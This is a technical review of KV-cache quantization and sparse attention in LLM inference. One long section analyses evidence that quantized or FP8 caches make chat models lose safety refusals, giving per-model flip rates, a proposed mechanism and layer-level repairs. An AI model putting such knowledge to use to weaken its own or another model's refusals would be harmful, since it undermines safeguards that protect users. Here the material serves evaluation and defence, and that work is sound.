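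A downloaded model can override the default cache format. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia's released 4-bit version of those models uses an FP8 cache unless the user changes the setting. Nvidia tested this version on 35 benchmarks, and the median score was 99.52% of the reference with the FP8 cache and 99.36% with an NVFP4 cache. The reference used 16-bit weights and an FP8 cache, so these figures mix the effects of the weights and the cache and include no comparison with a 16-bit cache.

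Neither vLLM study measured refusals. Their benchmarks cover only retrieval, mathematics, science and code. Zhang did not test refusals either, and says so.

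## Does KV-cache quantization weaken refusals?

KV-cache quantization can make models stop refusing, but the largest recorded drops in refusals occur when the model breaks down more generally. Smaller drops that are harder to notice also occur. Nearly all the evidence comes from one paper, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* by Xu and colleagues, which tested models that are now at least about two years old.

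### An early study of bias

An earlier study, *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues, 2024), found that quantizing the cache had little effect on bias. It applied several speed-up methods to three small chat models and measured six kinds of demographic bias. In one test, the model had to agree or disagree with stereotypes after being told to disregard its content policy. In another, it had to choose a man, a woman or a non-binary person to receive a benefit, such as a backstage pass.

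Quantizing the cache to 4 or 8 bits mostly left bias unchanged. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits had larger effects. With the AWQ method, Mistral-7B agreed with stereotypes significantly more often, though two Llama models did not. The software that Kirsten and colleagues used could not quantize Mistral's cache, so their cache results cover only Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B later proved to be one of the more robust models for refusals too.

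### Refusals in eleven models

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. These included 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 320 from HarmBench. Another 450 prompts came from XSTest, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are harmless but sound dangerous. The test also used 541 prompts from IFEval, with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and 63 of the researchers' own prompts. They used greedy decoding, no system prompt and replies of up to 256 tokens. A classifier model called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance.

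Most of these tests simulated the quantized cache by rounding each key and value to a given number of bits, converting it back and running attention in 16 bits. Within each layer, all the numbers in a token's key shared one scale and zero point. In Mistral-7B, that means one scale for 1,024 numbers, whereas NVFP4 uses one for every 16.

The table gives the refusal flip rate on AdvBench, measured against a 16-bit cache. The perplexity column compares a 4-bit cache with a 16-bit cache on Wikipedia text.

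| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit ÷ 16-bit | Flip rate, 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6,900 | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.10 | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.03 | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.19 | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.09 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
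| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.03 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.02 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 1.10 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.02 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

The bit width at which quantization becomes unsafe varies by model. At 4 bits, eight of the eleven models lost 5.4% or less of their refusals, but Qwen-2.5-7B had already broken down. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits and lost them at 2.

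Perplexity is a poor guide to refusals unless the model has collapsed altogether. Xu and colleagues call the collapse "silent" because an operator who watches only perplexity would miss it, but in their own tables this is true only of some of the smaller losses. Wherever a model lost more than 40% of its AdvBench refusals, its perplexity had risen about fivefold or more, which any operator who measured it would notice. Among the smaller losses, perplexity rose by 3% at 4 bits in both Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-34B, yet one lost 15.2% of its refusals and the other 1.8%. Llama's perplexity rose almost fivefold at 3 bits, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

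### Mistral-7B lost refusals and gained others

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of new refusals masking lost ones. The published percentages correspond to 328 refusals out of 520 requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, the model answered 50 of those 328 requests but refused 44 it had answered before, so the total fell by only six. At 3 bits, it lost 56 refusals and gained 58.

Many requests seem to have been borderline for the model, and rounding seems to have turned some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, rather than weakening the overall tendency to refuse. The 50 lost refusals still matter because the model now gives help it used to withhold. But someone sending it harmful requests at random would get about as many answers as before.

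Other results suggest that Mistral's refusals were unstable to begin with. When Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the requests, the flip rate at 4 bits varied between 1.5% and 13.8% with no trend. Mixtral-8x7B, from the same company, lost 10.0% of its HarmBench refusals with a simulated 8-bit cache that left its perplexity unchanged at 3.70.

The paper doesn't establish a noise floor by repeating the 16-bit run at a different batch size. It repeats some runs with three random seeds and gets identical results, but greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers, so these repeats can't replace that test. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, Mistral's flip rate at 4 bits was between 14.0% and 18.6%, so the loss isn't limited to greedy decoding.

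Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a net loss without a collapse. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by 26% and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%.

### Does incoherent text count as compliance?

The paper's main text gives Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity increase at 6 bits as 1,803-fold, but its appendix shows a rise from 6.52 to 1,803, which is 277-fold. At 4 bits, perplexity reaches 44,985. Guessing uniformly at random from Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 152,000, so the model is not far from random guessing, at least on Wikipedia text. A model in that state might produce nonsense, which would not help anyone commit a crime.

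Xu and colleagues checked this by having two people label 200 replies from four models without knowing which model or cache had produced them. The labellers counted a reply as compliance only if it gave some usable help, and they counted garbled text as a refusal. WildGuard agreed with their final labels on 94% of replies. In a separate sample of 200, Xu and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that judges whether a reply is unsafe. WildGuard had labelled 38 of the Qwen replies in that sample as compliance. Llama Guard must have rated at least 31 of those unsafe, because it disagreed with only seven of WildGuard's compliance labels across all models.

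That is real evidence that the damaged Qwen was producing more than noise. But the 200 replies were split among four models and between 16-bit and quantized caches, which leaves about 25 prompts per model. The appendix gives flip rates under the human labels of 90.5% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. A plain count over 25 prompts can't produce a rate of 1.0%, so these figures must involve extrapolation.

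On XSTest, however, Qwen with a 4-bit cache was scored as refusing 97.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 4.8%, and as complying with 60.4% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A working model that had only become less cautious would answer the harmless prompts. Qwen's IFEval score also fell, from 69.5% with a 16-bit cache to 16.6%. Many replies were probably badly damaged, and WildGuard's label probably depended partly on the prompt. The 90.3% is therefore good evidence that Qwen stopped producing proper refusals, but much weaker evidence that it gave usable harmful help that often.

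The method used to count refusals can change the result. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted part of the cache instead of quantizing it. A search for stock phrases showed refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, but a classifier found no drop, and a human reader agreed with the classifier on 53 of the 56 disputed replies. WildGuard is at least a better measure of refusals than a phrase list.

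At 2 bits, every model in the study refused far more harmless requests. Yi-1.5-9B's false refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe XSTest prompts it had refused before. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could no longer tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Perplexity also rose roughly tenfold or more in every model, so they had probably lost most other abilities too.

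Quantizing the cache to 3 bits sometimes made models more cautious. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 30.4% on harmless XSTest prompts and from 65.3% to 76.6% on HarmBench. Users of that configuration would mostly notice that the assistant was less helpful.

### FP8 caches in vLLM

Four-bit simulations say little about the FP8 caches that operators can switch on with a single setting. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, on a consumer GPU, with 100 AdvBench prompts:

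| Cache | Refusals | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99% | – | – |
| FP8, e4m3 | 93% | 7.1% (7 of 99) | 3.5–13.9% |
| FP8, e5m2 | 69% | 30.3% (30 of 99) | 22.1–40.0% |

These are the paper's most practically important results because they come from a real serving engine. The same model lost only 0.2% of its refusals with simulated 8-bit integers. The paper attributes the difference to FP8's short mantissa.

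The vLLM test counted only refusals, but Zhang ran the same model in a later version of vLLM and found that an e4m3 cache made its mathematics score collapse and raised its perplexity about 37-fold. Zhang also cites an earlier study in which a reasoning model built on Qwen scored 4.33% on the same mathematics test with e4m3 and 0.33% with e5m2. FP8 caches therefore severely damage these models' general performance, and e5m2 is worse than e4m3 for both mathematics and refusals.

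Qwen's refusals degraded less than its mathematics, although the two were tested with different vLLM versions and GPUs. The simulated 8-bit cache produced a similar pattern within a single study. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, and it failed 23% of the prompts it had passed before, but it lost almost no refusals.

### The proposed mechanism

Xu and colleagues argue that refusals are unusually easy to damage because of where the model represents them. Earlier research by others found that a small number of directions in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers passed between layers, largely control whether it refuses. Let h be such a vector with d numbers, and let its energy be its squared length. The paper defines a ratio:

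α = (energy in the refusal directions ÷ number of those directions) ÷ (total energy ÷ d)

If quantization adds the same amount of noise in every direction, then:

signal-to-noise ratio for refusals = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

If the overall ratio is 1,000 and α is 0.01, the ratio in the refusal directions is only 10. Perplexity depends on the whole vector, so it might barely change while the refusal signal becomes unreliable. The paper suggests an α between 0.001 and 0.01, which would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable. Its main argument for those values is conditional: if refusal directions carry that little energy, the gap between perplexity and refusals follows.

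A low α can't explain why Gemma survives 3 bits and Qwen doesn't. For that, the paper turns to outlier channels, which enlarge the rounding step for every channel that shares their scale. The expected squared error grows with the square of the step, so giving each channel its own scale would remove this fraction of the error in the channels that matter for refusals:

1 − (average of R_c²) ÷ R²

R_c is the range of a refusal channel and R is the range of the widest channel. If R is 40 and R_c is 0.8, separate scales remove 99.96% of the error. If R_c is 36 instead, they remove only 19%, because the shared step already suited the refusal channel fairly well. The paper calls the first case "outlier-crushes-safety" and the second "outlier-as-safety".

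### The per-channel diagnostic

Nobody knows in advance which channels matter for refusals, so Xu and colleagues estimate this from behaviour. They quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits, leave the others in 16 bits and count the lost refusals. The layer with the most losses is the critical layer. There they compare a single shared scale with a separate scale for each channel, and compute what they call Per-Channel Reduction:

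PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales ÷ flip rate with one shared scale)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the critical layer is layer 0, the first. Quantizing it alone flipped 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with per-channel scales, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%. Gemma-2-9B lost three refusals with a shared scale and none with per-channel scales, so its PCR is 100%.

The procedure also includes a count of the layers that cause substantial losses by themselves. In Yi-1.5-9B, quantizing any one of 33 of the 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals, so protecting one or two of them would do little. A high PCR with few sensitive layers suggests using finer quantization scales, while a low PCR suggests keeping the critical layers in 16 bits. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

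Three flips are a weak basis for a score of 100%. Across many random sets of 20 prompts, Mistral-7B's PCR ranged from 0% at the 5th percentile to 100% at the 95th. For Gemma, 96% of the sets contained no flips, which leaves the ratio undefined. The paper advises using more prompts in such cases. The ratio alone also doesn't determine which repair to use. Qwen-2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B have similar scores (54.5% and 50.0%), but the paper prescribes 16-bit layers for the first and finer scales for the second.

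A larger problem is that a high PCR doesn't show that the damaged channels have anything special to do with safety, only that shared scales caused the lost refusals. In the KIVI experiments, separate scales for the keys also restored Llama-2's performance on grade-school mathematics. A stronger test would apply the same treatment to the same layer and count both lost correct answers and lost refusals.

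### The repairs

The repairs work well by the paper's own measure. In the table, Group-64 means one scale for every 64 channels. The last column shows the average storage per number after the repair. It is calculated here from the number of protected layers or, for Group-64, from a 16-bit scale and zero point per group.

| Model and cache | Repair | Flip rate before | After | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
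| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | Layers 0 and 1 in 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | Layers 0 to 14 in 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 2.5 |

Xu and colleagues report 7% extra memory for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but those figures are the shares of layers kept in 16 bits. A 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache grows by about 21%. Phi's repaired "3-bit" cache is larger than a plain 8-bit cache, which lost only 0.6% of refusals and needs no diagnostic.

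For Qwen, it matters a great deal which layers are protected. Protecting the two layers that looked most important from their attention patterns left the flip rate at 88.9%, and Group-64 left it at 88.2%. Protecting more layers can also raise the flip rate. On the paper's own prompts, it was 8.3% with the first three layers kept in 16 bits and 16.7% with a fourth added.

KIVI, an existing quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, also removed much of the damage. At 4 bits, it cut Qwen's flip rate from 90.3% to 13.8% and Mistral's from 15.2% to 9.5%. In eight of nine models, quantizing only the keys caused 76% to 102% as much damage as quantizing both keys and values. The reported losses therefore depend heavily on the use of a simple quantizer that handles keys badly.

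### Qwen's first layer

The constant key bias described earlier, which dominates the keys in the first layer, explains the Qwen result more simply than a fragile safety mechanism does. Zhang found that, with an FP8 cache, keeping only that layer in 16 bits raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on 200 mathematics problems from 1.5% to 72.0%.

So layer 0 is the critical layer for refusals and also for mathematics. Every later layer works from the first layer's output, so damage there would harm almost anything the model does. Xu and colleagues describe Qwen's safety as concentrated in layer 0, but their layer scan would give the same result if all of the model's abilities depended on that layer.

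The bias also explains why KIVI helped. A separate zero point for each channel can absorb a constant offset, so the quantizer can use its steps for the part that varies. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* handles the offset more directly by subtracting the bias before rounding and adding it back afterwards. The aim was to restore retrieval accuracy, not to preserve refusals.

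Quantization may still harm a model's other abilities after its refusals are restored. When Zhang kept layer 0 in 16 bits and used vLLM's 4-bit format for the other layers, Qwen still scored 5.3 points lower on MATH-500 than with a 16-bit cache, and its perplexity was 78% higher. The format differs from the one in the refusal study, but an operator who protected two layers and then tested only refusals could miss such damage.

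The key bias can't explain every loss of refusals, because Llama models have no key bias and Llama-3.1-8B still lost 58.1% of its refusals at 2 bits. The channel explanation may well be right for that model, since KIVI cut the loss to 17.6%.

### Speculative decoding with a damaged target model

One might hope the target model's check in speculative decoding would catch, or at least reveal, a damaged cache. Xu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen as the draft model and Qwen-2.5-7B as the target, and quantized only the target's cache.

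| Target's cache | Refusals, own harmful prompts | Refusals, AdvBench | Draft tokens accepted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.2% | 87.5% | 38.8% | 25.3 |
| 8-bit | 57.9% | 85.0% | 38.6% | 20.6 |
| 4-bit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.5% | 17.0 |
| 3-bit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 24.2 |

The check offered no protection because strict acceptance reproduces the target model's distribution, including any damage from quantization. The acceptance rate measures only how often the two models agree. At 3 bits it was higher than normal, although the model no longer refused anything.

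The 4-bit case was easier to detect than Xu and colleagues suggest. Its acceptance rate and speed, which they call plausible, had both fallen by a third or more, and an operator who knew the usual values could have noticed the drop. The average entropy of the target model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, also rose from 1.29 to 2.28.

In the first row of the table, the same 16-bit model without speculative decoding refused 94.7% of the paper's own harmful prompts and 99.0% of AdvBench. Greedy decoding with strict acceptance should have produced nearly identical text with or without speculative decoding, so some other part of the set-up or scoring must have changed. This makes the exact percentages hard to trust, but it doesn't undermine the broader point that speculative decoding can't repair a broken target model.

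### Newer models and vLLM's accuracy results

vLLM's own studies found 93% to 100% of 16-bit accuracy with FP8 caches on newer models, and that is compatible with the refusal results. They left out the Qwen2.5 family, the only one for which anyone has reported large refusal losses with FP8. On 8-bit caches the two sets of results largely agree, since none of the eleven models lost more than 3.2% of its AdvBench refusals in simulation. Most of the alarming figures come from caches of 4 bits or fewer with one scale for an entire key, while the better 4-bit formats of 2026 use much finer scales and correct for large average keys.

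Good accuracy doesn't guarantee stable refusals. Mistral-7B lost 50 of its refusals while its perplexity hardly changed, and a mathematics benchmark might not have revealed the loss either. The risk seems greatest for models that already refuse inconsistently, because small errors can change more of their decisions.

The models in the refusal study are also a poor sample of what people use now. Ten of the eleven date from 2023 or 2024, the other is from January 2025, and none writes out long reasoning before it answers. Newer reasoning models may decide whether to refuse only after thousands of tokens, which lets more rounding error build up but also gives the model more chances to reconsider. The study's 256-token replies can't show which effect is stronger.

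As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated this finding. Zhang cites it, as do Chen and colleagues, but none of them repeated the test. The most useful next experiment would be to count the refusals a current model loses with vLLM's FP8 cache, alongside a second 16-bit run to measure the noise floor.

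## How do runtimes skip parts of the context, and how close is the result to full attention?

A serving engine can leave some tokens out of the attention calculation instead of storing every token less precisely. Attention often puts most of its weight on a small part of the context, so an engine that finds the right tokens can skip the rest with little effect on average scores. Scores tend to drop most on tasks that depend on one particular detail, and they drop further when the engine has deleted the tokens it skips.

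### The error from dropping tokens

For each query, a head's output is a weighted average of the values, o = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where the weights aᵢ sum to one. Suppose the engine drops tokens that together hold a share ε of the weight, then rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one again. Let k be the weighted average of the kept values and r the weighted average of the removed ones. Then:

- full output: (1 − ε)k + εr
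- sparse output: k
- error: ε(k − r)

The error is the dropped tokens' share of the attention weight multiplied by the gap between the two averages. The table shows how one number in the output vector changes when that share is 5%.

| Dropped values | Kept average | Dropped average | Full output | Sparse output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Far from the average | 1.0 | 21 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

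When the dropped values are far from the average, they supply 1.05 of the full output's 2.00, more than all the other tokens together.

Most methods rank tokens by attention weight alone, so they would drop the same tokens in both cases. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Is Matrix Approximation, Not Choosing from a Bag of Values*, argue that this is the wrong criterion. They construct an example with two tokens, one of which has 66 times the weight of the other. Keeping only the heavy token gives an error of 98%, and keeping only the light one gives an error of 3%. Their alternative is to rank a group of tokens by how much it reduces the error in the output:

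score = 2(o · c) − ‖c‖²

Here c is the group's contribution, meaning its weights times its values. In the table's second case, the tokens with 5% of the weight have a score of 3.10 and the rest have a score of 2.90. The formula leaves out the rescaling step, which some engines apply afterwards.

The dropped share also varies from head to head. In a head that spreads its weight almost evenly over 100,000 tokens, the heaviest 10,000 hold little more than 10% of it. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would do better, because its average is likely to be close to the overall average. But if one token holds most of the weight, a random sample will probably miss it. *vAttention* (Desai, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on a 25,000-token text and found that the better one changed between heads, and even between queries in the same head.

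These formulas cover one head in one layer. The next layer receives the altered output, and no simple formula gives the resulting change in the next-token distribution, so researchers rely on benchmarks.

### Deleting tokens for good

Cache eviction deletes entries before the user's next question is known, and the main methods differ in how they predict which entries will be needed.

- **StreamingLLM** keeps the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones. The first tokens stay because of the large share of attention they attract. Everything in between goes, whatever it contains.
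- **H2O** adds up the attention each token has received and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones.
- **SnapKV** deletes tokens once, after prefill. It measures which earlier tokens the last stretch of the prompt attends to and keeps those. People often put their question at the end, so this is a reasonable guide to what the first answer will need.

Suppose a user pastes in a long contract and asks for the payment date. The engine keeps the payment clause in the cache because it gets plenty of attention, and deletes the termination clause because it gets little. The user then asks how to end the contract. The model can compare the new query only with keys still in the cache, so it can't attend to the termination clause. The engine could recover the clause by running the contract through the model again, but that would give up the saving.

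Some information from the clause may survive in the cached vectors of later tokens, which attended to it during prefill. Those vectors might preserve the gist, but they seem less likely to preserve an exact name or number. Instructions at the start of a conversation, including safety instructions, can be lost in the same way.

### Selecting tokens for each query

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache and selects which tokens to attend to for each query, so a token skipped at one step is still available at the next. It saves time but not GPU memory, unless the engine moves the cache off the GPU.

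Quest, a method for the generation phase, divides the cache into pages of neighbouring tokens. For each page, it stores the smallest and largest value of the keys in each channel, and uses these to calculate an upper limit on the attention score of any token in the page. Suppose a page's keys run from −1 to 3 in one channel and from 0 to 2 in another, and the query is (2, −1). The channels can contribute at most 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 0 = 0, so no token in the page can score above 6. The engine reads only the pages with the highest limits. It can still choose the wrong pages, because the 3 and the 0 may belong to different tokens, and then every token in the page scores below 6.

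HashAttention stores a 32-bit signature for each token in each head and compares signatures instead of full keys. InfiniGen moves the full cache to main memory and keeps shortened keys on the GPU. It uses these keys to predict which tokens the next layer will need, then fetches only their cache entries.

During prefill, every token in the prompt has its own query, so a 100,000-token prompt produces about five billion query–key pairs per head. MInference reduces this number by giving each head a fixed type of pattern, chosen in advance by testing the model. One type covers the first tokens and the most recent ones. Another covers a few tokens that most queries attend to, plus tokens at certain distances back. The third covers selected blocks. MInference then works out the exact positions for each prompt. FlexPrefill chooses both the pattern type and the positions for each prompt, adding tokens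 until their estimated attention weight passes a threshold. SpargeAttention predicts the important regions while it runs, then uses the softmax calculation to skip more of the computation.

Sparse prefill alters the cache even though it deletes no entries. Each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output, so an approximation in one layer changes what the next one stores. These changes remain in the cache even if the model switches to full attention to generate the answer.

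All of these methods can speed up a model trained with full attention, which is a different case from a model trained to use sparse attention.

### Deletion and selection compared

*Comparative Characterization of KV Cache Management Strategies for LLM Inference* (Mamo, Kogiou and colleagues, 2026) tested H2O and InfiniGen on Llama-3.1-8B, with vLLM's full cache as the baseline. The tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks and varied the budget, the fraction of cached tokens each layer may use.

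With half the cache, both methods scored close to the baseline. With a tenth, InfiniGen lost about 6 percentage points on average, with much larger drops on some tasks. H2O lost 23 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, and 16 on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. With 2% to 4% of the cache, both methods scored close to random guessing on several tasks.

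These benchmarks don't closely match how operators would use the methods. Their prompts are short, so a tenth of the cache may be only ten or twenty tokens, whereas a tenth of a 100,000-token document is 10,000. The model also ranks fixed answers instead of writing its own, so errors can't build up over a long reply.

The second experiment is closer to real use. Mamo and colleagues took real chatbot conversations of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and added a fact at the start, such as the name of the user's dog. They asked about it at several later turns, with InfiniGen and H2O each limited to 30% of the cache. The model recalled the fact in 94–96% of tests with the full cache, 92–94% with InfiniGen and 70–78% with H2O. H2O's score was 17% below the baseline in the shortest conversations and 27% below in the longest.

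This result would be expected if deletion causes the loss, since nothing in the intervening turns would cause H2O to keep the dog's name. But the two methods also select tokens differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. A cleaner test would use one selection rule and compare deleting the rejected tokens with skipping them.

InfiniGen had better recall but was much slower. In a test with a 10,000-token prompt and 8,192 tokens of output, vLLM took about one minute, H2O about three and InfiniGen more than 16, mostly because InfiniGen kept moving data to the GPU. H2O was also slower than vLLM, but it used roughly half as much GPU memory.

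H2O also fits badly with fast modern attention routines, because it needs every attention weight to compute its totals and those routines avoid storing the weights. Mamo and colleagues' version ran out of memory at 10,000 to 12,000 tokens unless they split the prompt into chunks. Tokens in different chunks then didn't attend to each other, so H2O used incomplete totals to choose what to delete. An operator who uses a published H2O budget in a system that splits prompts this way may therefore get worse results than the original paper reported.

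### vAttention's error guarantee

Desai and colleagues designed vAttention to let the operator choose how much error to allow. It always includes the first tokens, the recent tokens and those that a selector such as HashAttention predicts will have the highest scores. It then randomly samples the remaining tokens and scales up the sampled tokens' contribution to account for the ones it skipped. If it samples 500 of 50,000 remaining tokens, each sampled token counts 100 times.

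The guarantee has two settings, a tolerance ε (here an error size, not a share of the weight) and a failure probability δ:

Pr(‖sparse output − full output‖ > ε × ‖full output‖) ≤ δ

To meet it, vAttention adjusts the size of the random sample. Attention divides a weighted sum of values by a sum of exponentials, and the sample has to estimate both. For the sum of exponentials, the required size is about:

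b = (z × n × σ / (ε × D))²

Here n is the number of remaining tokens, σ is the standard deviation of their exponentials, D is the full sum, and z is 1.96 for a 5% failure probability. If n is 100,000, σ is 1, D is 200,000 and ε is 0.05, then b is about 384, less than half a percent of the remaining tokens. If a few heavy tokens raise σ to 10, b rises to about 38,400. The selector therefore matters a great deal, because it removes heavy tokens before sampling starts.

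The guarantee depends on a large-sample approximation and on vAttention's estimates of σ and D from a small preliminary sample. It also covers each head separately, so with a 5% failure probability, about 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B can miss the tolerance on an average token. It does not limit the change in the next-token distribution.

Desai and colleagues tested vAttention on seven hard tasks from RULER, a set of artificial long-text tests, with 32,000 tokens of context. The sparse methods read about 10% of the tokens. The "exact top tokens" method calculated every score and then kept the tokens with the highest scores. This saves no time, but it shows how well a perfect selector would do.

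| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 88.7 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| Exact top tokens | 87.2 | 64.9 | 64.4 |
| Exact top tokens + vAttention | 88.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| HashAttention | 81.9 | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| HashAttention + vAttention | 86.6 | 65.1 | 56.9 |

Random sampling recovered most of HashAttention's loss on the two Llama-based models but only about a quarter of it on Mistral. The exact selector lost little on any model, so most of HashAttention's loss came from failing to find the heaviest tokens. All these runs used full attention to process the context and switched to sparse attention for the question and answer, so they don't measure the effect of sparse prefill.

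In the same paper, Desai and colleagues tested answers of up to 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024. The DeepSeek model averaged 36.7% over four runs with full attention and 35.0% with HashAttention and vAttention. The difference is half a problem out of 30, but single runs ranged from 26.7% to 46.7%, so a loss of several points could easily have gone undetected. They measured speed only with the cache in main memory, and had not yet written the optimized GPU code an operator would want.

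### RULER results from October 2026

Wan and colleagues compared three sparse prefill methods with full attention at context lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. One of them, SeerAttention, adds a small trained component that predicts which blocks matter. The table shows RULER scores for the original methods, before Wan and colleagues changed the ranking rule.

| Method and model | Average, full | Average, sparse | 128k, full | 128k, sparse |
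|---|---|---|---|---|
| MInference, Llama-3-8B (long-context version) | 84.4 | 87.0 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| SeerAttention, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0 | 87.6 | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| FlexPrefill, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.7 | 89.2 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| FlexPrefill, Qwen2-7B | 68.8 | 70.8 | 17.8 | 20.7 |

Sparse attention scored higher than full attention on three of the four averages. Skipping irrelevant tokens may sometimes help a model that handles long contexts poorly, and MInference's 5.4-point gain at 128,000 tokens is hard to dismiss. The smaller differences may not reflect any real effect of sparse attention. The table lists Llama-3.1-8B with full attention twice, and its two scores at 128,000 tokens differ by 1.9 points, presumably because the test set-ups differed. That difference is larger than FlexPrefill's one-point gain at the same length.

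Scores on some single tasks also change much more than the averages do. On InfiniteBench, whose texts average about 214,000 tokens, FlexPrefill lowered Llama's overall score only from 48.1 to 47.1. But on a task where the model must find the value stored under one key in a long list, the score fell from 60 to 44. A gain of almost seven points on a number-finding task offset much of that loss.

Replacing weight-based ranking with the error-based score raised the key-value result to 54.4 and improved all eight averages in the paper, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. That consistency is some evidence for the idea, but the size of the gain depends on a tuning choice. A few value vectors can be very long, and in some settings the score works better when it caps their length. For FlexPrefill on Llama, the RULER gain was 0.76 points with the best cap Wan and colleagues tried, which the headline result uses,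 and less than 0.1 with the other two.

### Is approximating attention hard in the worst case?

All these methods depend on patterns in ordinary text. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026), Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues concluded that no algorithm could be both fast and accurate on every possible input. Their conclusion relied on an assumption that was found to be false a month later.

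Full attention over n tokens takes about n² comparisons. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time is at most n²⁻ᵠ for some fixed q above zero, such as n¹·⁹⁹. If every value lies between 0 and 1, an algorithm that ignores its input and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. According to the theorem, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error when the length of the keys grows in proportion to log n and the size of their entries in proportion to √(log n). If either grows more slowly, known algorithms are already fast and very accurate.

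The proof turns the closest-pair problem into an attention problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, the closest-pair problem is to find a vector from each list such that the two differ in about as few positions as possible. The proof builds the queries from one list and the keys from the other, so that similar vectors get high scores. It then adds dummy keys, whose score corresponds to a chosen distance. Real keys can have the value 1 and dummy keys the value 0. The output is then near 1 if a real key is closer to the query than the chosen distance, because that key outweighs all the dummies, and near 0 otherwise. Any approximation with an error safely below 0.5 can distinguish these cases, and repeating the test at different distances finds a close pair. A fast way to approximate attention would therefore also solve the closest-pair problem fast.

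Haverbeck and colleagues extend the argument to a stored KV cache. Under the same assumption, they show that an algorithm can't guarantee a good answer to each new query in much less than n steps, even if it can spend a long time organizing the cache beforehand. Within that limit, it also can't reliably find a small set of tokens with a substantial share of the weight, even when a single token holds that much. Quest and similar methods attempt this task, but they aren't guaranteed to succeed on every input.

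The assumption is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true when each of its clauses has at most k terms. Under SETH, as k grows, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of variable values. Under the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero.

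Both hypotheses were refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT for every fixed k, with a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted ETH. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

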